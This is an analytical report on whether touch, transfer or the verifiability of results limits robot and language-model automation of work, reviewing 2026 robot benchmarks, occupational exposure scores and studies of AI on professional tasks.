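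In November, Parada (2026) introduced *Gemini Robotics 2.5* as DeepMind's most capable model of this type. DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks, including tying bows on gift boxes and moving liquids with a pipette. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a Chinese report on the release, gives some of the results. The success rate for closing a toolbox lid rose from 0% with the earlier model to 93%. It rose from 29% to 75% for moving a hanging cup to a table, and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

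The same model was also used in a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo 2, picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. One Gemini model kept track of the job while another moved the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time, but 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), another Chinese news report, notes that DeepMind did not disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts it included or how fast the line ran.

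A 96% success rate is impressive for a humanoid but low for a factory. If that rate is per bracket and the errors are independent, a set of ten brackets would be complete only about two-thirds of the time. At the 99.9% that some roboticists report for warehouse picking, the set would be complete 99% of the time.

Eka, a start-up founded by MIT's Pulkit Agrawal and a former DeepMind researcher, has also attracted attention for its robot's dexterity. *This New Robot Could Be The Next Step In Replacing Humans* (Hively, 2026) describes the robot screwing in a light bulb, handling keys and sorting chicken nuggets. Most companies train robots largely on recorded examples, but Eka's system practises for thousands of hours in a simulation that includes mass and inertia, so it learns how forces affect the things it handles. These are demonstrations, and a robot that screws in a bulb on video may still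 have a low success rate, as DeepMind's 36% illustrates.

### Can a chatbot drive a robot?

Until recently, general-purpose language models were of little use for controlling a robot's movements. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them in July on simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. After each movement of the robot arm, the model received pictures of the scene and force readings from the gripper. The best model completed 5.5% of the tasks, and several completed none. The models did much better when they supervised a policy already trained to move the arm, but the combination still did worse than the policy alone. With older models, the combination lost most of the policy's performance, while the best recent models closed most of the gap and helped with tasks that the policy couldn't do by itself.

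Language models were already good at writing a robot's software. In 2025 Anthropic asked employees with no robotics background to program a robot dog, an experiment that Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) revisit in *Project Fetch*. A newer model working alone was about 20 times faster than the best human team, according to Backlist's *Anthropic's Project Fetch* (2026), but the dog still failed to fetch the ball.

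Control of movement improved quickly after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes the model using a cheap robot arm to paint a copy of a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge over five attempts. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, used it to control a real two-armed robot that had to select the right object. The model succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 30% for conventional control software. This result comes from a data company's own small experiment, and choosing an object is easier than assembling one.

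These models still seem better at understanding a scene than at handling what is in it. RoboColiseum, a simulated competition, compared four of them with specialised robot policies in October. *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese article on the results from 新智元, reports that the language models were far better at following instructions and judging where things were. But all four did worse than the leading specialised policy at opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. In one test, a model recognised a cooking pot but took hold of it awkwardly. When the instruction told it to grasp the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands, so it could evidently make the right movement but had not selected it without being told.

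Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) covers a wider range of work. In the November test, language models controlled a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands. Each model could keep notes and had five practice runs at a task before facing ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best performer, succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, while Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43.

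The results varied widely by task. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor. All the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine. The test was a simulation, where contact between objects is simpler than in reality, so success at fitting parts may not carry over fully to a factory.

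Progress has been fast enough to make the February assessment out of date. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five robot benchmarks. The share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. General-purpose language models now hold the top two places in its ranking. But robots are still slow, and most of the tasks Playground tracks on real robots remain unsolved.

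### Touch, setting or transfer?

The pattern in Rivière and Denain's ratings has three plausible explanations. Robots might struggle with tasks that need touch, with tasks that demand transfer, or with work outside structured environments, which are workplaces arranged so that objects and events are predictable.

The table below sorts the 14 tasks. A task's need for touch counts as high if a person with numb fingertips would probably do it much worse. These ratings are judgements based on the anaesthesia experiments, which did not test tasks such as cleaning a kitchen. The five industrial tasks count as structured because a firm can arrange a bench or warehouse around the robot. A task counts as needing transfer if Rivière and Denain's definition of it explicitly requires objects, places or recipes that are new to the robot.

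| Task | Need for touch | Setting | Transfer required | Level in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting parcels | Low | Structured | No | Validated in lab |
| Folding laundry | Low | Unstructured | No | Validated in lab |
| Tidying a bedroom | Low | Unstructured | No | Validated in lab |
| Watering plants | Low | Unstructured | Yes | Significant limits |
| Transporting a person in a building | Low | Unstructured | No | Pilot |
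| Delivering food | Low | Unstructured | No | Pilot |
| Underwater inspection | Low | Unstructured | No | Production |
| Picking mixed goods | High | Structured | No | Production |
| Connecting cables in a computer | High | Structured | No | Significant limits |
| Inserting small objects | High | Structured | Yes | Significant limits |
| Assembling furniture | High | Structured | Yes | Early research |
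| Cleaning a kitchen | High | Unstructured | No | Significant limits |
| Taking out the rubbish | High | Unstructured | No | Significant limits |
| Cooking | High | Unstructured | Yes | Early research |

With a good predictor, tasks predicted to be easy should be at "validated in lab" or higher, and tasks predicted to be hard should be below that. Need for touch correctly classifies 12 of the 14 tasks, all except picking mixed goods and watering plants. Need for transfer correctly classifies 11. The setting correctly classifies 6, which is slightly worse than chance.

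This supports the argument about touch better than its critics might expect, but the scores are sensitive to how a few tasks are classified. If kitchen cleaning and rubbish count as low-touch tasks, the score for touch falls to 10. If furniture assembly and inserting small objects count as unstructured work, the score for setting rises to 8. The score for transfer partly follows from the definitions used, because a robot that has opened only one lock cannot meet a definition that requires new keys.

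Rivière and Denain also chose the tasks instead of sampling them. They wanted tasks that matter economically, that use skills with other applications, and that robots had attempted often enough to assess. Adding three more kinds of navigation or assembly could change the scores considerably. The table therefore can't show what share of all physical work depends on touch.

In the following three pairs of tasks, the demand for touch is similar, but robots are further along where the work is more orderly or the objects vary less. Amazon's Vulcan has to control its grip carefully, but it works in surroundings that Amazon has arranged for it. A robot putting away shopping in a home would need a similar grip without that advantage. CATL's robots connect flexible cables in a factory, but nobody has shown a robot doing so inside a cramped computer case. Robots fold towels commercially, but not a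 family's mixed laundry.

The key in the lock poses a different problem for the argument about touch. Holson, the roboticist whom Brooks quotes on folding towels, included it in a set of 15 challenges for humanoids that he expected to last a year or more. In the Scientific American interview *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, he says Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months using cameras alone. He had thought that turning a key and spreading peanut butter would require force sensing. Instead, the policy learns to estimate force from a camera on the robot's wrist, which shows how the rubber fingers and the object deform. When the robot spreads peanut butter, for example, the camera shows the knife bending and the bread squashing.

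Touch still matters here because the robot needs information about force, but it can get this without touch sensors. Difficulty with variety, rather than lack of feeling, keeps the robot out of people's homes. Holson thinks it might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. He estimates that each step towards handling more variety takes about ten times as much data.

Later results also fit the argument about touch poorly. Gemini Robotics 2 with grippers did better at precise insertion than at general pick-and-place, although insertion depends more on contact. In the humanoid simulation, the best model fitted parts perfectly but could not load laundry. Playground's ranking compares policies by their odds of beating an older one, π0. On precision tasks, the top policy's odds did not measurably improve in the year to August 2026, then rose 21-fold in three months.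 If touch were the main obstacle, such precise work should have been among the last to improve.

Touch may have scored well in the table because tasks that need it tend to need precision too. Folding a towel tolerates small errors, but a key has to line up with the lock almost exactly. The need for precision would also explain why the setting is such a poor predictor. The sea is disorderly, but a submersible filming a pipe can drift a little without ruining the job. Rivière and Denain similarly conclude that autonomy works where the surroundings are "controlled or forgiving".

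Need for transfer best fits the evidence as a whole, provided that a task's tolerance for error is also considered. It explains why the key remains a demonstration, why towels became a business before clothes did, and why delivery robots stay in small zones. But it doesn't explain why connecting computer cables is difficult even without new objects, or why Vulcan can handle a huge variety of goods, although Vulcan always works in the same place. It also can't explain the gap between fitting parts and loading laundry in the humanoid test, because every task in that test took place in new scenes.

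Robots are also starting to get better at transferring skills to new bodies and settings. DeepMind's smaller Gemini Robotics model, which runs on the robot itself, typically needs fewer than 200 examples to adapt to a new two-armed body. 宋 (2026) reports in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* that, according to Apptronik's chief executive, the robot at Mercedes-Benz needed a few weeks of extra training and lost little performance when it moved to the real production line. He has a commercial interest in saying so, and sorting brackets on a production line doesn't show that a robot could assemble an unfamiliar wardrobe in someone's bedroom.

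## Do measures of exposure to robots track the need for touch?

Scores of exposure to robots don't directly measure how much a task depends on touch, so they aren't necessarily a better guide to this than a table of fourteen tasks, even though they cover nearly every occupation. Researchers have built these scores in three ways: from the text of patents, from the abilities that occupations require, and from ratings of individual tasks. The resulting rankings of jobs are broadly similar. One result seems to show that touch hardly matters, but that is mostly because of how the researchers calculated it.

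### Scores from patents

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, Webb (2019) measured how much the text of patents for a technology overlaps with descriptions of the tasks in each job. If many robot patents describe stacking boxes, for example, a job that involves stacking boxes gets a high score for exposure to robots. Low-wage jobs were the most exposed to robots, middle-wage jobs to software and high-wage jobs to AI.

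Patents are dated, so a researcher can compare the scores with what happened to jobs as a technology spread. Webb did this for industrial robots and software, and found that employment and wages fell in highly exposed occupations. The paper then uses the size of those effects to predict the effects of AI, which assumes that AI will affect exposed jobs in much the same way as robots and software did.

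A patent shows that somebody has worked on a problem, but the invention may not work well enough to sell. A company can patent a gripper that detects slipping objects years before the gripper is reliable, and a hard problem may attract more patents than an easy one. Work that needs fine touch could therefore get a high exposure score partly because it is hard to automate.

*How exposed is work to robotics?* points out that the patent scores also reflect the robots of past decades. Those robots were mostly machines programmed for repetitive factory tasks. So the scores are better evidence about which jobs welding arms affected than about which jobs a robot with fingers might affect next.

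### Scores from abilities

*How exposed is work to robotics?* starts instead from what robots might eventually be able to do. Researchers at MIT and New York University calculated its score, Robotics Occupational Exposure (ROE), for 774 American occupations.

1. A language model extracted the types of robot capability named in 78 academic, industry and standards documents, and merged them into 16 capabilities.
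2. Another language model rated how closely each capability relates to each of the 52 abilities that O*NET uses to describe occupations, such as manual dexterity, stamina and written comprehension. It rated each of the 832 pairs 20 times on a scale from 0 to 4. The researchers averaged these ratings and divided by 4 to get a number X between 0 and 1.
3. For each ability, the researchers added up X across all 16 capabilities. The total, R, shows how closely the ability relates to robotics as a whole.
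4. For each occupation, they took the average of R across the 52 abilities, giving more weight to the abilities that the occupation needs most.

The formula for the last step is

ROE = Σ(Rₐ × Wₐ) / Σ(Wₐ), where Wₐ = (importance / 5) × (level / 7)

Here a is an ability and Σ is the sum over all abilities. O*NET gives the importance of each ability to the occupation, on a scale up to 5, and the level of the ability required, on a scale up to 7.

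Suppose a job used only manual dexterity (R = 7.00) and written comprehension (R = 1.06). If O*NET rated dexterity at 4 for importance and 5.25 for level, its weight would be 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. If written comprehension had a weight of 0.1, the job would score about 6.2. If the two weights were swapped, it would score about 1.9.

The researchers then rescaled the scores so that the average occupation scores 0 and one unit is one standard deviation, a measure of their spread. Pile-driver operators score highest, at 2.11, followed by sewing machine operators, hand sewers and logging equipment operators. Truck drivers and airline pilots are also in the top 20. University teachers of foreign languages score lowest, at −2.38, just below political science teachers and telemarketers.

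The high scores for sewing, which has largely resisted automation, show how little ROE depends on what robots can do now. When the researchers asked the language model for ratings, they told it to "assume the robot possesses the stated capability" and to ignore cost, reliability and whether today's robots could do the work. ROE therefore suggests which jobs robots could affect if they acquired all 16 capabilities, and the researchers call it an upper bound. It can't show whether or when robots will acquire a sense of touch good enough for sewing.

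A much simpler score produces nearly the same ranking. The researchers gave a 1 to each of O*NET's 19 physical and movement-related abilities and a 0 to the other 33, without using the robot capabilities. The correlation between this ranking and the original was 0.93, where 1 would mean that the two were identical. Pilots score higher on ROE than on the simple version because their work depends on spatial orientation, and dancers score lower because robotics has less to do with stamina. But ROE mainly separates physical jobs from desk jobs, so it can't be used to learn much about which physical jobs need touch.

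### Removing one capability at a time

In the removal test, the researchers recalculated ROE with one capability left out at a time and measured how far occupations moved in the ranking on average. They then did the same for eight groups of related capabilities. In the table below, a move of one percentile point is about eight places out of 774.

| Group | Average move when one capability is removed (percentile points) | Average move when the whole group is removed |
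|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Grasping and handling 1.5; tool use 1.2; dexterous and in-hand manipulation 1.2; handling soft or complex objects 0.7 | 11.6 |
| Locomotion | Movement over terrain 1.9; movement through air or water 1.2 | 3.8 |
| Interaction with people | Physical collaboration and assistance 2.5; communication 0.7 | 2.9 |
| Navigation | Path planning 1.1; mapping and localisation 1.1 | 2.1 |
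| Maintenance and autonomy | Monitoring and maintaining itself 1.2; carrying out missions independently 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Cognition | Reasoning about tasks 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Perception | Visual and environmental perception 1.2; touch and force sensing 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Work with other robots | Collective coordination 0.6 | 0.6 |

Removing touch and force sensing moved the average occupation by about three places, the least of any capability, while removing physical collaboration moved it by about 19. The test can't show that robots don't need touch for most work.

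Part of the reason is that the capabilities overlap. Removing the four manipulation capabilities one at a time moves the average occupation by a total of 4.6 points, but removing all four together moves it by 11.6 points. Without grasping, the other three still connect robots to manual work, so the ranking hardly changes. Touch overlaps with manipulation in a similar way, because a robot uses touch mainly when it handles things. But the researchers group touch with vision, so removing a whole group never removes touch and manipulation together.

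The test also measures how distinctive a capability is, not how necessary it is. If touch contributed exactly a tenth of R for each of the 52 abilities, removing it would lower every occupation's score by a tenth before rescaling, and the ranking would not change. The result would be zero even if no robot could do any physical work without touch.

Another problem is that the researchers asked the language model how far using a robot capability would involve each human ability. For touch and manual dexterity, this means asking whether sensing contact involves moving the hands quickly. The more relevant question for automation is whether moving the hands quickly to grasp and assemble things requires sensing contact, and the answer could be very different.

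In the ratings for manual dexterity, all four manipulation capabilities got the maximum of 1.00, and physical collaboration got 0.97. Touch and force sensing got at most 0.38, or about 5% of the total of 7.00. Yet the experiments with numbed fingers show that people's dexterity depends heavily on touch. Because the method gives touch so little weight in manual dexterity, removing touch will inevitably make little difference to the results.

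The researchers checked the ratings in several ways, including repeating them with a different language model. The new ratings of individual pairs had a correlation of 0.81 with the originals, and the final scores for occupations had a correlation of 0.98. The second figure is only limited evidence that the ratings are reliable, because even the simple version, which uses no ratings, ranks occupations in nearly the same order. The ratings for touch could therefore be badly wrong without much effect on the final scores.

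They also asked seven people to rate 50 of the pairs. People and the model put the pairs in a similar order, but people saw a closer connection than the model did in 82% of them. The researchers therefore recommend using ROE only as a ranking.

### What O*NET leaves out

Any score that relies on O*NET's abilities has a more basic problem, which is that O*NET does not rate touch, such as how well a worker needs to feel pressure, texture, temperature or slip. Twelve of its 52 abilities are sensory. Seven concern sight, including night vision, depth perception and telling colours apart. Three concern hearing, and two concern recognising speech and speaking clearly.

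The word "touch" appears only once in the definitions of the 52 abilities, under "time sharing", the ability to switch between several activities or sources of information. Even the definition of reaction time gives sounds, lights and pictures as examples of signals, but nothing felt by touch, such as an object slipping in the hand.

The dexterity ratings are an imperfect measure of the need for touch because they describe movement. O*NET defines manual dexterity as moving the hands quickly to grasp, manipulate or assemble objects, and finger dexterity as making precise finger movements with very small objects. These ratings would overstate the need for touch in a pianist, who needs excellent finger dexterity but gets much of the important feedback by ear, and understate it in a doctor feeling for a lump, who needs excellent touch but moves slowly.

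Researchers have also drawn opposite conclusions from dexterity ratings. Autor, Levy and Murnane treated finger dexterity as a sign that machines would take over the work, while Frey and Osborne treated it as a sign that the work would be hard to automate. Jobs that depend heavily on manual dexterity usually score higher in ROE, because dexterity is closely related to what robots are meant to do. The ratings alone can't show which interpretation is right. That requires a theory of how machines will do the work, and the theories disagree about touch.

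Because O*NET rates abilities only for whole occupations, testing whether touch limits automation also requires information about individual tasks.

### Scores from individual tasks

Anthropic's index is closer to what such a test needs, because it rates tasks separately and concerns what robots can do today. According to 최, the study covers about 19,000 tasks in some 900 occupations. A language model rated whether robots that have already been demonstrated can do each physical task. The researchers combined these ratings into a score for each occupation, giving more weight to tasks that take up more of the working day. The score runs from 0 to 3, depending on the settings in which robots can do the work.

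- **0:** robots can't do the task, even in a highly controlled setting.
- **1:** robots can do it only in a setting designed for them, such as an assembly line.
- **2:** robots can do it in a fairly orderly workplace, such as a warehouse.
- **3:** robots can do it in unpredictable surroundings, such as a public road.

Physical tasks take up 46% of all working hours in the United States, and robots can do 74% of that work in at least one of these settings. Together, these give Anthropic's figure of 34% of all working hours, most of it in limited settings. The remaining physical work, about 12% of all working hours, is work that robots can't do in any setting. Any work that robots can't do at all because of their poor sense of touch must be within this 12%. Poor touch could also be one reason robots can do other tasks only in orderly places, where a firm can present each object in the same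 position.

When Anthropic combined its robot ratings with exposure to language models, about 20% of working time was exposed to neither. At most 12 percentage points of that can be physical work, so at least 8 must be non-physical. Anthropic describes the unexposed work as either highly interpersonal or dependent on physical skills that robots lack.

Nursing and general repair work have low scores, which 최 attributes to direct contact with patients and to the delicate hand skills that both kinds of work can require. Today's robots can do little of this work even in highly controlled settings, so disorder in hospitals and homes can't fully explain the low scores. This supports the argument about touch better than anything in the scores based on patents or abilities.

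Delicate hand skills involve more than touch. Someone repairing a boiler may have to reach behind a pipe, turn a screw hard without damaging its thread, and work out why the boiler stopped. A nurse changing a dressing has to respond when the patient flinches. Robots could fail at either job for several reasons, and a single rating for each task can't separate them.

Packing's rating of 97% may be due as much to suction cups and standard boxes as to skilled handling, so it doesn't show whether packing needs less touch than repair work.

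Using a language model to rate the tasks adds uncertainty. O*NET describes most tasks in a single sentence, which seldom mentions how much force a worker uses or whether the worker can see the object. The ratings also depend on what the model infers from edited demonstration videos. If its training data contained the claim that robots are bad at delicate work, the model might rate such tasks low for that reason. The scores would then repeat the belief they were being used to test, as in Frey and Osborne's forecast.

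*How exposed is work to robotics?* cites evidence that language models tend to rank occupations correctly but get the overall level of the ratings wrong. If that is also true of Anthropic's ratings, the finding that driving is more exposed than nursing is more reliable than the 74% figure. The share of working time is also partly estimated, because workers tell O*NET how often they do each task, not how long it takes.

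### Where the scores disagree

The three kinds of score rank jobs in a similar order. Across the 332 occupations that all three cover, ROE correlates at 0.79 with Webb's patent score and 0.77 with Anthropic's index, and those two correlate at 0.70 with each other. But all three rely on O*NET's job descriptions and give high scores to physical work, so some agreement would be likely even if they were all poor at distinguishing one kind of physical work from another.

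The jobs on which the two measures disagree are therefore more useful for learning about touch. ROE measures how closely a job is related to robotics, while Anthropic's index measures what robots have shown they can do. A job with a high ROE and a low score on Anthropic's index involves the kind of work that roboticists are trying to automate but have not yet managed to. If the need for touch is a major obstacle, it should be common among these jobs.

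Dentists and oral surgeons are in this group, with high scores on ROE and scores near zero on Anthropic's index. Both rely on touch for much of their work, as when a dentist probes a tooth for decay. Repair work also fits. As a group, installation and repair occupations score 0.92 standard deviations above average on ROE, but robots can do little of the general repair work that Anthropic assessed.

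Optometrists have the same combination of scores, but they depend much more on sight than touch. Like dentists and surgeons, they do precise work close to a patient's face, where a mistake could cause serious harm. Precision and contact with patients would explain the scores of all three occupations, including optometrists, whose scores the need for touch doesn't explain.

Bank tellers and casino cash handlers show the opposite difference, scoring higher on Anthropic's index than on ROE. Counting banknotes by hand is delicate work because the notes are thin, flexible and tend to stick together, but machines have counted them with rollers for decades. If these machines are why tellers score higher, this is another case in which a machine avoids the need for touch by doing the task differently.

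These occupations are among those whose two rankings differ most, and there are too few of them to establish a pattern. Someone could rate how much touch each of the 774 occupations needs and check whether this predicts the gap between the two scores. Even then, the result would describe robots in 2026 and wouldn't show which jobs they will be able to do later.

### Fifty years of wages and employment

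Anthropic also compared its index with the history of American jobs and found that, over the past 50 years, wages and employment fell further in the jobs most exposed to today's robots than in other jobs. Webb found a similar pattern for past automation, though the two scores come from very different material.

This suggests that exposure scores identify something real about jobs, but it is much weaker evidence that robots caused the declines. Anthropic's ratings describe robots that exist in 2026, and most of those could not have replaced anyone in 1980. The declines in exposed jobs must have had earlier causes, possibly including older kinds of machinery. Employers may also have spent decades making some jobs simpler and more repetitive, which would have reduced wages at the time and made the jobs easier for robots to do later.

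Workers in exposed jobs are also more likely to be men, and they tend to have less education and lower pay, so anything else that held down the pay of less-educated workers would affect the comparison. In separate research on AI and the labour market, Anthropic explains that trade policy and the business cycle can obscure a technology's effects, so economists often compare more exposed workers with less exposed ones. This works well for a recession that affects everyone alike, but less well for imports, which threaten jobs in a clothing factory far more than jobs in a hospital.

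The most useful comparison for the argument about touch would be among physical jobs. Comparing all jobs mainly sets physical work against desk work, and desk workers could do better for reasons unrelated to touch. If touch has protected workers, physical jobs that need a lot of it should have kept more of their employment and pay than those that need little, among workers with similar education and in industries facing similar import competition.

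Autor, Levy and Murnane's data don't settle the question. Manual work declined after 1970 whether they measured it by finger dexterity or by coordination of eye, hand and foot, and dexterity is a poor measure of touch.

### Testing whether touch predicts later automation

The direct test is to measure how much touch each task needs and then see which tasks robots later learn to do. Anthropic estimates progress of 2% a year. If the share of today's physical work that robots can't do had shrunk at that rate for 50 years, robots could have done about 29% of the work at the start, compared with 74% now. At the same rate, halving the remaining 26% would take about 34 more years.

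An average of 2% could hide large differences between tasks. Suppose that robots become able to do 3% of the remaining low-touch tasks each year, but only 1% of the remaining high-touch tasks. After ten years, they would be able to do about 26 of every 100 low-touch tasks they can't do today, and about 10 of every 100 high-touch ones. With a difference that large, the need for touch would help predict which tasks robots will be able to do next. If robots learned both kinds at the same rate, knowing that a task needs touch would not help predict when they will be able to do it.

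A convincing version of the test would have several steps.

1. Draw tasks at random from a broad list, so that the researcher's interests don't influence the selection.
2. Measure the need for touch without considering robots. One way is to time people doing each task with normal fingers and again with numb fingertips, as physiologists did with the match. Thick gloves would be cheaper, but they also make it harder to move the fingers.
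3. Separately record how much precision each task needs, how much the objects vary and how orderly the workplace is.
4. Establish which tasks robots could do at the start, using evidence from that time.
5. Check again some years later, and compare tasks that differ in their need for touch but are similar in the other respects.

Tasks that need touch often need precision too, so a fair comparison would be plugging in a cable the robot can see versus plugging in the same cable behind a cabinet. Both need the same precision, but behind the cabinet the robot has to rely on feel or find some other source of information.

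A researcher who wanted an answer sooner could apply the test to the past, for example by rating tasks for touch and checking which ones robots became able to do between 2016 and 2026. But people who know what robots can do now might unconsciously rate those tasks as needing less touch. A language model might do the same if its training data included recent robots. The raters would therefore need to work from measurements or from descriptions written before 2016.

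For this test, Anthropic's estimate of yearly progress covers what robots can do, and the numbed-finger experiments show how to measure the need for touch. *How exposed is work to robotics?* comes close to combining the two by comparing ROE with Anthropic's index to identify jobs where robots' abilities lag behind roboticists' ambitions. But it compares occupations at a single moment and doesn't measure touch.

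## Has judgement stayed human?

People use the word "judgement" for at least four different things, and a packer who finds a dented tin may need all of them.

- **Prediction from cues:** the packer estimates from the look of the dent how likely the tin is to leak.
- **Weighing outcomes:** the packer decides how bad a leak would be compared with the cost of replacing the tin.
- **Handling an open-ended problem:** the order is a birthday present, the shelf is empty, and the packer has to think of something sensible to do.
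- **Being answerable:** if the tin leaks, the packer or a supervisor has to explain the decision and may lose a job over it.

### Predicting and weighing

Machines are often better than people at predicting from cues when they have enough recorded cases to learn from. The skin cancer system that matched dermatologists is one example. Another comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), in which Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a program on past arrests to predict which defendants would cause trouble if a judge released them before trial. In a simulation, using its predictions could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

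Both figures come from the same predictions. Choosing between them means deciding how much defendants' freedom matters compared with everyone else's safety, and the program's predictions don't settle that.

The tin raises the same issue on a smaller scale. Suppose a replacement costs R, a leak would cost L in refunds and lost customers, and p is the probability of a leak. Shipping the dented tin is the cheaper choice if

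p × L < R

If replacing a tin costs $2 (R) and a leak costs $50 (L), the packer should ship any tin whose chance of leaking (p) is below 4%, including one that a camera puts at 1%. If that tin contains baby milk and the firm counts a leak as a $500 loss, the cut-off falls to 0.4% and the packer should replace it. A better camera would improve the estimate of p, but it could not measure what L should be.

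The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb reserve the word "judgement" for choosing values such as L. In their book *Prediction Machines* (2018), they argue that judgement in this sense becomes more valuable as prediction gets cheaper. Their paper *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reaches a more qualified conclusion, that better prediction raises the return to some kinds of judgement and lowers it for others.

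Even where people still do the weighing, this may not protect many jobs. Once a manager has chosen L, software can apply it to every tin in the firm's warehouses, so the packers no longer need to use their own judgement. Language models can also suggest a value for L, since people have written a great deal about what matters to them. Whether the suggestion is good depends partly on whose interests should count, which a test of accuracy can't establish.

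### How language models crossed the old line

Autor, Levy and Murnane expected computers to help people with nonroutine cognitive work, such as legal writing, but not to replace them. Language models can now do such work themselves because they learned from what people have already written, including millions of legal letters.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, measured how often language models' work is good enough to use. They began with O*NET tasks in which a language model might save at least a tenth of the time, and collected 12,078 realistic examples of 6,648 such tasks. Five of 41 models attempted each example. People experienced in the work rated each response from 1 to 9 by how they thought a manager would see it. A score of 7 or more meant the manager could use the response without edits.

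Across all the models, including small and old ones, 60% of responses reached that standard. About half were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the leading models' share of usable responses rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

Legal work had the lowest success rate, at 49.8%, and the written part of installation and repair work had the highest, at 69%. Tasks that took ten times as long were only about 6.6 percentage points less likely to get a usable response.

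The ratings are a limited test of judgement for two reasons. The raters judged each document without seeing its consequences, and a letter can read well and still lose the case. Someone had also put the work into a written request beforehand, and working out what to ask for is often the hard part of an open-ended problem.

Whole projects are a harder test. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave real freelance projects to AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. People judged whether a client would find the result at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. By November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 met it on 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Two other leading models scored about 21%.

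This is much faster than the eight to ten percentage points a year that Mertens and colleagues found for single tasks. The two results may be compatible, because a project has many steps and a mistake in one can spoil the rest. If a project had ten independent steps, an agent that got each step right 69% of the time would finish 2.5% of projects, and one that got each right about 92% of the time would finish 41%. Steady progress on single tasks can therefore look like a sudden jump to someone who buys finished projects.

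OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that in October, agents working on the company's own research completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Staff decide which tasks to hand over, so the figure doesn't describe research in general. Still, Autor and colleagues had listed forming and testing hypotheses among their examples of work that computers would only assist.

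### Is the new line between work that can be checked and work that cannot?

Some researchers think that whether work can be automated now depends on how easily its results can be checked, rather than on whether it is routine. Developers now improve language models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. A program can test whether code runs thousands of times an hour, but it can't test whether a company chose the right strategy. If training works best where scoring is easy and reliable, models should improve fastest at work that can be checked, and people should keep more of the rest.

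Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set more by changes in people and organisations than by the models' abilities.

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, turn the idea into a score for every American occupation. A language model first decides whether each of 17,951 O*NET tasks needs a physical body. If it does, the task scores zero, which happened to 43.9% of tasks. The model rates each remaining task from 1 to 10 on eight features:

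- how objectively somebody can verify the result
- how cheaply a computer can simulate the setting
- how much of the relevant information the model can observe
- how little the task varies
- how short the chain of decisions is
- how quickly and precisely feedback arrives
- how easily software can reach the necessary tools
- whether the task leaves a finished product to inspect

The task's score is

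RL = (S − 1) / 9 × 100

where S is the average of the eight ratings. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with more weight on the important ones.

Data entry keyers have the highest score, 76, followed by proofreaders and payroll clerks. Dishwashers, stonemasons and 45 other occupations score zero. Executives have the lowest average score of any seniority level, and mid-level staff have the highest.

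Much of this ranking would have looked familiar in 2003, because record-keeping and calculation were already the standard examples of routine cognitive work. The boundary of what can be automated has moved mainly for programming, which is nonroutine but easy to test, and for running complex equipment. Power plant operators score high because instruments immediately show whether their decisions were right, and a computer can simulate the plant.

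Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink compare their ranking with the influential exposure score in *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2024), which is based on whether a language model could halve the time a task takes. Chief executives and musicians score high on that measure but low on the new one, while power plant operators show the opposite pattern. Across all occupations the two measures have a correlation of 0.91, but this falls to 0.38 when they cover only tasks that don't need a body. The measures differ mostly on research, engineering and writing. An editor can save time with a language model, for example, but two good editors may disagree about whether the edited chapter is better.

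The score is a weaker test of the hypothesis than it looks, because verification is only one of the eight features. A task that got the minimum of 1 for verification and 8 for every other feature would still score 68 overall, not far below a tax preparer's 71. Mental health counsellors score slightly above the median occupation, even though the rubric gives the results of psychotherapy as its example of an outcome experts can't agree how to judge. The score also predicts what training could achieve, and nobody has yet compared it with the tasks firms go on to automate.

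The results on open-ended work count against a sharp line at judgement. Most of the tasks in Mertens and colleagues' data have no single right answer, yet models produced usable work for most of them and improved across the whole range. The share of freelance design projects that agents complete rose about sixteenfold in thirteen months, although no program can certify that a design is good enough for a client. OpenAI's figures don't fit a sharp line either. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users, even though such code is easier to test than most office work. A test may not cover everything the code has to do, however.

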